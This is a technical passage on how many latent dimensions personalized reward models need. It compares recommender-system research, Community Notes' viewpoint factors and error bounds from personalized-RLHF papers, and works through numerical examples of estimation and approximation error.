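The proof first uses a Taylor expansion to write each entry as an approximate inner product of two high-dimensional vectors, one for the person and one for the item. It then uses a random projection to map all these vectors into a much smaller space while roughly preserving their inner products. The number of dimensions this space needs depends on the number of vectors and the accuracy required, not on the original number of dimensions. Each new dimension is a random mixture of the original ones, so it need not correspond to any taste or genre.

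Budzinskiy objects that C_u and C_v grow very fast with the number of traits. With t traits, the constants in the proof are larger than t^t, which is 10 billion for ten traits. He reduced this to exponential growth in t. The rank grew slowly in Udell and Townsend's simulation with 1,000 traits, but Budzinskiy attributes this to all the trait vectors having length one. That made each entry a function of an inner product, one of the narrower classes of functions that his own bounds cover.

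*Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* (2019) cites the theorem to justify using low-rank methods to rank items from pairwise comparisons when the items' scores vary smoothly with known characteristics. Budzinskiy's objection applies to that argument too.

The theorem is also of little use for tables of realistic size. Even if C_u and C_v were zero, the bound for the Netflix table at ε = 0.1 would be about 46,000, which is more than the number of films. The bound is useful for a much coarser approximation, where the error in each entry can be as large as half the maximum possible value. If ratings are plain inner products of trait vectors, the random-projection result that Budzinskiy uses then guarantees a rank of at most 863, however many traits there are. A rough fit with several hundred dimensions is therefore weak evidence about how many tastes people have.

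As the first section noted, such theorems give no reason to expect a rank as low as eight. They also do not imply that eight dimensions would capture most of the variation, because they limit the largest error in any entry and do not show that the spectrum falls quickly. If ratings were sums of 1,000 independent, equally important traits, the best eight-dimensional fit to a very large table would capture only about 0.8% of the variation. A spectrum that is still steep after accounting for noise is therefore evidence of a small basis, at least for the items in the table.

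### What too few dimensions cost

A model can have too few dimensions even when its average accuracy looks good. In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) fitted the same factorization method as Rendle and colleagues, using 64 to 4,096 dimensions on MovieLens 20M and the Million Song data, and 8 to 512 on the smaller Epinions dataset. The smallest models recommended popular items far more often than larger ones did.

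They also measured coverage (the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one person's recommendations) and how evenly recommendations were spread over the items. Models with more dimensions could score better on both. Some pairs of models had almost the same recall but very different coverage, so a developer who looked only at recall might choose the smaller model without noticing its lower coverage.

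One reason is that a model with few dimensions can represent only a few rankings. With one dimension, every person's ranking is either the same list or its reverse. Two basis rewards with signed weights allow at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten responses. In general, d dimensions allow at most n^(2d) rankings of n items. Most people's rankings may be close to one that the model allows, but those of someone with an unusual combination of tastes may not be.

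Popular items restrict the rankings further. If nearly everyone prefers certain hits to certain obscure films, the model's weights must preserve this order. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that any item whose vector lies in a particular region around the hits must also rank above the obscure films, whether or not a given person likes it. The region grows as more hits or obscure films are added.

The effect can build up over time. In a simulation, Ohsaka and Togashi trained a model on half of each person's history, recommended 50 items to each person, added the recommendations that people had liked to the training data, and retrained the model. Models with more dimensions discovered more of what people liked, though on MovieLens 20M, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round and better afterwards. On the Million Song data, the model with 64 dimensions kept collecting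 data on only a small proportion of the songs.

A reward model could narrow its own data in a similar way. If developers train a language model with too few basis rewards, its responses may stop varying along the missing dimensions. Later raters could not express preferences on those dimensions, so the new comparisons would seem to confirm that the small basis was enough. When accuracy levels off at a few basis rewards, researchers should therefore check it separately on raters with unusual preferences and on unusual responses.

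### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a very small basis to decide what the public sees. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core model predicts each rating with the same formula as the Netflix model:

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

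Here i_u is the rater's general tendency to find notes helpful, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. f_u and f_n are single numbers that represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. When a rater compares two notes, i_u cancels, which leaves a rank-two model in which every rater gives i_n a weight of one and f_n a weight equal to their own f_u.

A recommender would show people notes that match their viewpoint, but Community Notes ignores the viewpoint term when it scores a note. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40. Suppose μ is 0.2 and raters have viewpoints of +0.6 or −0.6. A note with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.8 gets predicted ratings of 0.98 from one side and 0.02 from the other. If three-quarters of its raters are on the side that rates it higher, its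 average is 0.74, but it doesn't count as helpful because its i_n is below 0.40. A note with i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0 gets 0.7 from everyone and does count as helpful. The fit also penalizes i_u and i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoints, which favors explaining support by viewpoint where possible.

The designers of Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, chose a single viewpoint factor to avoid overfitting a small dataset (*Birdwatch*, 2022). The dataset is now far larger, but *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that the open-source algorithm still uses one factor. The choice of one factor therefore doesn't reflect a finding that people disagree in only one way.

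Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one factor is enough. They fitted the model with zero to three factors to 55.7 million ratings from 531,000 raters and measured the error on a held-out 2% of ratings. In a harder test on notes about COVID and about Ukraine, they learned the raters' viewpoints from eight other topics and kept them fixed. They then fitted the notes' positions to half of the ratings on the new topic and predicted the other half.

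| Viewpoint factors | Error, all topics | Error, COVID notes | Error, Ukraine notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | 0.3835 | 0.3831 |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.3348 | 0.3517 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.2705 | 0.2822 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | not tested | not tested |

A second factor clearly improved predictions, while a third added almost nothing. The results for COVID and Ukraine rule out an explanation that the PRISM experiments left open. The raters' viewpoints came from other topics, so they could not simply reflect who tends to rate notes about COVID. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the second viewpoint number among raters, the improvement disappeared. This is strong evidence from real judgments that a few shared dimensions can carry over to new subjects.

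The study also shows that a spectrum can be misleading. When Andreou and Sirivianos scrambled all the ratings at random, a second factor accounted for half of the variance in the notes' fitted positions but did not improve predictions. In the real data, the factors in the three-factor model accounted for 36%, 33% and 31% of this variance, which would suggest that they were nearly equally important, but the third did little to reduce held-out error.

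Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the two factors as left–right politics and trust in institutions. Other researchers found that X's own factor aligns with independent measures of left–right position, which supports the first interpretation. The second is less certain. The extra dimension that carried over to COVID and Ukraine correlated only weakly with the supposed trust factor from the main fit, so it may be a different mixture of the same two viewpoints.

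Raters may disagree in more than two ways, even though adding a third factor gives only a small gain. By the formula in the section on estimation, ratings this sparse can reveal a factor only if it shifts them by at least about 0.1 standard deviations of the noise. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research on legislatures which found that strong party divisions can make votes look one-dimensional even when members disagree about several issues. Ratings of notes about contested political posts may also hide other differences between raters in this way.

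Adding a factor would not by itself change which notes X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divide raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. These most divisive notes have low helpfulness scores in both the one-factor and the two-factor model, so the current rule would still reject them. The one-factor model does not show that people at one end of the second dimension find these notes helpful.

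### Films recur, but prompts rarely do

The average film in the Netflix data has nearly 6,000 ratings, while most responses in PRISM have a single rater. If the Netflix ratings were spread evenly across users and films, the smallest detectable factor would shift ratings by 0.03 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 0.34 for the shared prompts in Community Alignment. Preference data would therefore give a lower estimated rank than film data even if the tastes were equally varied. The true rank of preferences could be higher than that of film tastes, because a film catalogue is finite while new prompts keep raising subjects that people may weigh differently.

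### People choose what they rate

Netflix customers mostly rated films they had decided to watch. Koren and colleagues found that predictions improved when they included which films a customer had rated, regardless of how many stars the customer gave. They gave each film a second vector, summed these vectors over the films a customer had rated, and added the scaled sum to the customer's weights. People's choices of what to rate therefore contain information about their taste.

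This selection can change the estimated rank in either direction. If people who hate horror never watch it, only fans rate horror films, so the ratings show little of the disagreement and the estimated rank falls. But patterns in what people come across can also add factors unrelated to liking, which raises it. In preference data, the rater usually doesn't choose the responses, so dislikes are easier to observe. In PRISM, however, raters chose the prompts, so personal weights can partly reflect topics.

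### A comparison removes what both responses share

Two responses to the same prompt are usually about the same topic, whereas two films can differ in genre, period, language and cast. Suppose a rater's reward is the sum of their interest in the topic and their judgment of the answer. Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels the interest, just as it would cancel a lenient rater's extra stars. Many of the strongest film factors describe the kind of film, so they resemble interest in a topic more than judgment of an answer. Because that interest cancels, reward gaps between responses have a lower rank than ratings of whole items.

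A choice between two responses provides at most one bit of information, while a rating from 1 to 5 can provide up to 2.3 bits. Comparisons may therefore reveal fewer dimensions than the same number of ratings, even if the raters' tastes are the same.

### Every new response is a cold start

The Netflix model learns a separate vector for each film from its ratings. It can represent any pattern of taste that enough customers share, even if descriptions of the films could not explain it. But it has no vector for a film that nobody has rated, which recommender researchers call the cold-start problem. A reward model faces this problem with every new response, so it has to compute the basis rewards from the text.

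The recommender most like a reward model is one that works from descriptions of items. Koren and colleagues give the example of the Music Genome Project, in which trained analysts score every song on hundreds of characteristics. Such a system can handle a new song immediately, but it cannot represent a taste that depends on something the analysts did not score. Likewise, a reward model misses tastes that its text features do not capture, which lowers the estimated rank. Imperfect features can also raise the estimated rank. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, a model benefited from 32 learned features although the raters used only 13.

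The film data could show how large this loss is. An analyst could compute each film's vector from plot summaries and reviews instead of learning it from ratings, then test the model with different numbers of factors on films withheld from training. If the error stopped falling at 20 factors instead of continuing to fall at 1,000, a similar plateau in a reward model might occur because of its text features and not because human taste is simple.

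## How much the error bounds lose when the rank is wrong

If a reward model has too few basis rewards, some of its error remains however many answers the raters give. Most theorems about personalized RLHF leave this error out by assuming the model has the right number of basis rewards. Simple algebra shows the effect of having the wrong number, and a few papers prove bounds that allow for this error.

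### Bounds that assume the right rank

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyze N raters who each compare n pairs of responses. As in LoRe, the analyst learns K basis rewards from d fixed features of each response and fits K weights for each rater. The analyst then trains a language model for that rater. The value gap is the average reward a rater loses by using this model instead of a target, such as the best possible model for that rater. Apart from a constant factor and a small regularization term, the bound is

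value gap ≤ C √( a K ln(𝒩/p) / (Nn) + b (K + ln(N/p)) / n ),

and it holds with probability at least 1 − p. The number 𝒩 measures how many distinguishable sets of reward functions the model can represent. For linear basis rewards, ln 𝒩 grows roughly with dK + NK, the number of parameters. C depends on how well the training pairs cover the responses that the target model would give, while a and b depend on the link between rewards and choices.

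The first term is mainly the error from learning the basis that all the raters share. The second is the error from fitting one rater's weights, which adding more raters does not reduce. Park and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can guarantee a value gap much smaller than √(K/n). For linear basis rewards, their upper bound is about √K times this limit.

The constants are too large for the bound to predict the size of the error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the paper's definitions give a ≈ 6,400 and b ≈ 70 for the logistic function. (The paper states κ, a component of a, as the reciprocal of what its own definition implies.) With K = 8, 1,000 raters, 50 answers each and p = 0.05, the second term alone allows a value gap of about 5, even with C set to one, while the largest gap possible with such rewards is 2. The bound is therefore useful only for showing how the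 error changes with K, n and N.

The theorem assumes that every rater's reward is exactly a weighted sum of the K basis rewards. It also assumes coverage, meaning that the raters' weights vary enough in all K dimensions. If N raters with weight vectors of length one were spread evenly over K directions, every squared singular value of the weight matrix would be N/K. Park and colleagues require the smallest squared singular value to be at least a fixed fraction of N/K.

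For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 raters care only about detail and ten care only about warmth. The squared singular values are 990 and 10, compared with 500 each for an even spread. The model correctly assumes that the rank is two, but only ten raters provide information about warmth. If each gives 50 answers, the model has only 500 answers from which to estimate how warmth depends on 1,000 features. It would therefore poorly predict the preferences of an unseen rater who cares about warmth.

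Agreement between raters also weakens coverage, because the model has no separate term for the average reward. If most raters want nearly the same thing, most of their weights point in the same direction.

Park and colleagues prove a similar bound for an unseen rater whose weights are fitted to a basis learned from other people. That rater's reward must also lie in the space the basis spans, because no weights can reproduce a reward outside it.

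*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) uses known attributes of the rater, such as age and education, instead of fitting weights to each person's answers. The reward is xᵀΘφ, where x lists the rater's attributes, φ lists the response's features, and Θ is a matrix of rank K. With d_x attributes, d features and T answers in total, the value gap is at most of order √((d_x + d)K/T). Without the low-rank assumption, the bound would be of order √(d_x d/T). For the sizes used in the paper's simulations, which are 20 attributes, 29 features and rank three, the low-rank assumption halves the bound.

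This model gives two raters with the same attributes the same reward. It would have missed most of the variation among Higashi's artwork raters, whose tastes were nearly unrelated to their age and stated interest in art.

Lee and colleagues' proof also shows where a wrong rank would affect the confidence bound. Their method estimates the K most important directions and discards the part of Θ that lies outside them. If the rank is right, the discarded part is a product of two estimation errors and quickly becomes negligible as raters give more answers. If the true rank is higher than K, some of that part remains no matter how many answers raters give, and so does the corresponding term in the bound. Lee and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

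They justify the low-rank assumption with research suggesting that variation in preferences is "often governed by a small number of latent factors." They cite four papers, but most provide little evidence about people. One is about fine-tuning language models efficiently, Park and colleagues assume the shared basis, and Fan and colleagues derive approximately low rank from an assumption that preferences are smooth. The fourth introduces LoRe, which did no better than a single reward for everyone in either rerun on PRISM.

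### The error floor

Suppose that rater i's true reward gap for a pair is z·(Bw_i + δ_i). Here z is the difference between the two responses' features, the columns of B are the basis rewards, and δ_i is the part of the rater's taste that the basis lacks. For simplicity, suppose that the features are uncorrelated with variance one, and that the columns of B have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to δ_i. If the model gives the rater weights v, its mean squared error on reward gaps is

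‖w_i − v‖² + ‖δ_i‖².

As the rater makes more comparisons, v gets closer to w_i and the first term, which is estimation error, shrinks. The second term, which is approximation error, stays the same, so the root-mean-square error tends to ‖δ_i‖.

A basis can partly make up for a missing feature if it includes a correlated one. Suppose humor is missing from the basis but informality is included, and funny responses are usually informal. A rater who likes humor will get a higher weight on informality, so the floor comes only from the part of the taste for humor that informality can't predict. This stops working if a new language model writes funny responses in a formal style. The floor can therefore rise when the responses change, even if the raters' tastes stay the same.

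The logistic function changes the size of the floor but does not remove it. Maximum likelihood minimizes log loss instead of squared error. If the true gap is g and the model predicts h, the expected excess log loss is

½ σ′(t)(g − h)²

for some t between g and h. The slope σ′ is never above 1/4. If no true or predicted gap is larger than G, the slope is never below γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)). Lee and colleagues use the same two limits in their proof.

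Averaged over pairs, the lowest excess log loss the basis allows is between γ‖δ_i‖²/2 and ‖δ_i‖²/8. The weights that achieve it have a mean squared error between ‖δ_i‖² and ‖δ_i‖²/(4γ). The logistic function can therefore make this error at most 27% larger than its minimum, ‖δ_i‖², if gaps stay below 1, and up to 5.5 times the minimum if they reach 3.

A floor can matter in practice and still be hard to detect in log loss. If ‖δ_i‖² is 0.1, the excess log loss is at most 0.0125. When gaps are small, this difference would need about 640 held-out answers to reach two standard errors, even if the analyst could compare the model with the true rewards.

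### A bound with the floor built in

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, prove a bound that does not require the true rewards to be low-rank. Their method starts from an initial reward model and changes its parameters for each rater. The change for rater i is a matrix BW_i, where B is the same for everybody and has K columns. The true changes only have to be bounded in size. Up to a constant factor,

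value gap ≤ √( estimation error + (1/ν)√(Σ_tail/N) + b_i ).

These terms are defined using one large matrix that holds all the raters' true changes side by side. Σ_tail is the sum of its squared singular values beyond the first K, and ν is its K-th squared singular value divided by N. b_i is the squared size of the part of rater i's change that the best rank-K approximation misses. With unlimited answers the estimation error disappears, but the other two terms remain unless the true changes have rank K or less.

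The remaining terms probably overstate the error caused by a wrong rank. If the average missed variance Σ_tail/N is 0.01 and ν is 1, the bound on the average value gap tends to 0.01^(1/4), or about 0.32, but the root-mean-square size of the missing part is only 0.1.

The bound for the average rater does not need b_i, because the average of b_i over raters is Σ_tail/N, which the other term already covers. But this average can be small even when the model fits a few raters badly. Suppose the basis fits 990 raters perfectly and misses everything that distinguishes the other ten from the average rater. If each rater's deviation has variance 1, the average missed variance is 0.01, yet for those ten raters the model is no better than a single reward for everybody.

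Liu and colleagues also tested their method on TL;DR with Llama-3 8B, where it predicted 74.65% of choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. They used only the five workers with the most comparisons, too few to show that a larger population shares a small basis.

### Penalizing rank instead of fixing it

Oh and colleagues prove a bound for the nuclear-norm method described in the section on estimation, which penalizes extra dimensions but does not forbid them. Each of N raters ranks n items drawn at random from a catalogue of M. Let E be the root-mean-square error of the estimated rewards, let s_1, s_2, … be the singular values of the true reward matrix divided by √(NM), and let

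ε = √( (N ln D + M (ln D)²) / (nN) ), with D = (N + M)/2.

Apart from constants, their theorem states that for every rank R,

E² ≤ ε√R · E + ε(s_{R+1} + s_{R+2} + …).

Oh and colleagues call the first term estimation error and the second approximation error. Unlike the error floor of a fixed-rank model, the second term is multiplied by ε and shrinks as the raters rank more items. The penalty weakens as data accumulate, so the method can use more dimensions. The theorem holds for whichever R gives the lowest bound, because R is not a setting of the method.

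When the matrix is only approximately low-rank, the error falls more slowly as answers are added. When the rank is exactly R, the error is of order ε√R, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. For approximately low-rank matrices, Oh and colleagues assume that the sum of s_j^q is at most ρ for some q between 0 and 1. The error is then of order √ρ · ε^(1 − q/2). With q = 1, the slowest case, halving the error takes 16 times as many answers.

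This result transfers poorly to language-model responses. It requires each rater to rank at least 24 items and different raters to see items from the same catalogue. If every response is new, M is at least nN, so ε is at least ln D and collecting more answers cannot make it small. The factor in front of the exact-rank bound is also large, exceeding 5 million if no rater's rewards for two items differ by more than 1. This factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which Oh and colleagues attribute to a weakness in their proof, since the error in their simulations grew at most linearly.

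Both this bound and the average version of Liu and colleagues' bound limit the error averaged over raters. Fan and colleagues instead bound the largest error in any single entry of the reward matrix, so their limit would also apply to each error for a rater with unusual tastes. Their method needs raters to compare items from a common catalogue.

### How many dimensions are worth fitting

An example that leaves out the theorems' large constants shows the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 1,000 raters who make 50 comparisons each, and each answer gives the difference in reward between two options plus noise of variance 1. Suppose also that the raters' deviations from the average reward have a total variance of 1, so using the average reward for everyone gives an error of 1.

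Each added dimension needs one weight per rater and one parameter per feature. The estimation error is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of answers, so each dimension adds

1/50 + 1,000/(1,000 × 50) = 0.04.

Each dimension added to the model contributes 0.04 of estimation error, so adding one reduces the total error only if it accounts for more than 0.04 of the variance. With five equally important dimensions, each accounts for 0.20, so the best model includes all five and has an error of 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. If the k-th dimension's variance is proportional to 1/k², the best model includes only the first three. They add 0.12 of estimation error and leave out 0.17 of the variance, for a total error of 0.29. With 100 equally important dimensions, each accounts for only 0.01, so adding any of them would increase the error.

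The table gives the lowest error for each case, with the best number of dimensions in parentheses.

| Variation between raters | 1,000 raters, 50 answers each | 100,000 raters, 50 answers each | 1,000 raters, 500 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal dimensions | 0.20 (5) | 0.10 (5) | 0.02 (5) |
| Variance falling as 1/k² | 0.29 (3) | 0.21 (5) | 0.10 (12) |
| 100 equal dimensions | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 0.40 (100) |
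| Separate model for each rater | 20 | 20 | 2 |

Adding raters makes the basis more accurate but doesn't help fit any one person's weights. With 100 equal dimensions, personalization is useless at 50 answers per rater, even with 100,000 raters, but it helps considerably at 500 answers per rater.

Separate models are so inaccurate because each fits 1,000 parameters to only 50 answers. A penalty that pulls each model towards the average would prevent most of the excess error. But 50 answers can change a rater's parameters in at most 50 directions. If tastes are spread evenly over all 1,000 features, even noise-free answers therefore leave an error of 0.95.

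The numbers depend on the constants. A comparison under the Bradley–Terry model contains at most a quarter as much information as the measurement assumed here, which raises the error added by each fitted dimension to at least 0.16. At 0.16, the best errors in the first column become 0.80, 0.55 and 1.00. Five equal dimensions are now harder to fit than a spectrum that falls as 1/k², because most of the falling spectrum's variance is in its first dimension.

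### Too few dimensions or too many

The next table again uses the original constants and the spectrum that falls as 1/k². It shows the error with 1,000 raters when the analyst fixes the number of basis rewards in advance.

| Dimensions in the model | 50 answers each | 500 answers each | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
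| 10 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With 50 answers, models with one and ten dimensions do about equally well, and a model with 25 does worse than no personalization. With 500 answers, the one-dimensional model hardly improves, but the 25-dimensional one becomes useful. More data therefore reduces the error from too high a rank, but not the error from too low a rank. Penalizing the rater weights also reduces the error from too high a rank, so once raters give plenty of answers, it is safer to choose too many dimensions and penalize the weights than to choose too few.

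The theorems do not reflect this difference. If K is higher than the true rank, raters do not vary along some of the K dimensions, which violates Park and colleagues' coverage condition. In Liu and colleagues' bound, ν falls to zero and the bound becomes infinite. A model can still predict well when these conditions fail. Barreto and colleagues got good predictions with far more learned features than their simulated raters used.

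Coverage can also be poor when the rank is right but the spectrum falls steeply. If the kth dimension's variance is proportional to 1/k², the tenth dimension has only 6% of the variance it would have if the first ten shared the total equally. The artwork ratings in Higashi's study have a steep spectrum of this kind. Approximately low rank therefore does not guarantee that these theorems apply.

### From missed variance to wrong orderings

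A squared error of 0.1 is hard to interpret. A more useful measure is how often a model orders two responses as the rater would without noise. Let s be the share of the variance in true reward gaps that the model misses. If its weights are otherwise perfect, its predictions have a correlation of √(1 − s) with the true gaps. If the true and predicted gaps also follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, they have the same sign with probability

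1 − arccos(√(1 − s))/π.

Noise in raters' answers lowers a model's measured accuracy. The last column below gives values for raters who follow their true ordering 80% of the time, using Gaussian noise to approximate the logistic noise.

| Missed share of variance | Agreement with the true ordering | Accuracy on noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 78% |
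| 0.2 | 85% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 58% |

A model that misses a tenth of the variance reverses one ordering in ten, but its measured accuracy falls by only about two points, because the wrong orderings are mostly close calls, on which the rater's own answers are least consistent. In the PRISM experiments, two points is no more than the differences between competing methods, so accuracy can level off while an error floor of this size remains undetected.

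For this conversion, s has to be a share of all the variance in reward gaps, including the variance that raters have in common. Suppose the average reward accounts for half of the variance and raters' deviations from it account for the rest. Using the average reward for everyone then agrees with the true ordering on 75% of pairs, and a perfect personalized model agrees on 100%. A basis that captures half of the variance from deviations misses a quarter of the total, so it agrees on 83%, which is only a third of the possible gain over the average reward.

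If most pairs have one clearly better response, large gaps are more common, and a model with the same missed variance makes fewer mistakes than it would under the Gaussian assumption. The model makes more mistakes if an analyst selects controversial pairs, as in several of the datasets.

### A floor from too few raters

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that also fails to reach zero with unlimited answers, but for a different reason. They ask how far a model's average loss on the training raters can be from its average loss on the whole population. Each loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed model, N raters and n answers each, the difference is at most

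(1/(3N)) [ g + √( g² + 18gN (V_within/n + V_between) ) ]

with probability at least 1 − p, where g = ln(2/p). V_within is the variance of the loss from one answer to another by the same rater, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance of raters' average losses.

More answers per rater reduce only the first variance. A group of 20 raters may be unrepresentative, and asking the same people more questions can't fix that. Suppose V_within is 0.05, V_between is 0.01 and p is 0.05. With 20 raters, the number in the TL;DR training groups, the bound is 0.150 at 50 answers each and 0.148 with unlimited answers. With 1,000 raters and 50 answers each, it is 0.010.

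A second theorem shows that the expected loss of the model selected by training is at most the loss of the best model in the class plus a similar term that grows with the variety of models in it. A rank that is too low raises the loss of the best model. Collecting more raters or more answers does not remove this increase, although more raters do remove the error from an unrepresentative sample.

For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a newly drawn rater. That total excludes the additional answers needed to fit each rater's weights, a step that Barreto and colleagues treat as part of the model in order to apply the bound to unseen raters. The result is therefore consistent with the first section's point that raters who give K or fewer answers can't help to distinguish one basis from another. A study with eight basis rewards would still need considerably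 more than eight answers from each person.

### Letting raters depart from the basis

Robust multi-task methods in statistics offer a compromise between a shared basis and separate models. They keep the missing part δ_i in the model but penalize its length. The fit minimizes

Σ_i [ loss of rater i at Bw_i + δ_i + λ‖δ_i‖ ].

The length in the penalty is not squared, which allows the method to set a rater's departure to exactly zero. To see how it works, suppose that the basis is known, the loss is half the squared distance from a rater's separately estimated parameters, and u is the part of that estimate outside the basis. The solution is

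δ̂_i = (1 − λ/‖u‖) u if ‖u‖ > λ, and zero otherwise.

A rater whose apparent departure could be noise gets the ordinary low-rank reward. A rater with a larger departure keeps it, shortened by λ.

This gives a simple guarantee. If λ is at least as large as the noise in u, then

‖δ̂_i − δ_i‖ ≤ the smaller of ‖δ_i‖ and 2λ.

The first limit means that allowing departures never raises the error outside the basis above the low-rank model's floor. The second means that this error is never much larger than a separate model's. As a rater gives more answers, λ can shrink towards zero, and the floor disappears.

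The penalty also protects the basis when the analyst learns it at the same time. Without departures, a rater's influence on the basis grows with the square of the distance between their taste and the basis. With this penalty, it grows only linearly once the distance exceeds λ, so a few unusual or careless raters have less effect on the predictions for everyone else.

The method needs many answers from each person. With 1,000 features, noise of variance 1 and 50 answers, the noise in u has a length of about √(1,000/50) = 4.5, so the method will almost always set a missing taste of length 1 to zero. The guarantee improves on the floor only when 2√(1,000/n) is below 1, so n, the number of answers from the same person, must exceed 4,000. Bradley–Terry comparisons carry less information, so they require at least 16,000. The TL;DR workers made about 4,000 comparisons each, which is at best near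 the lower threshold.

Restricting the departures to 20 features would reduce these requirements to about 80 and 320 answers. The method could then correct only for tastes those 20 features capture, so the error floor would remain for all other tastes.
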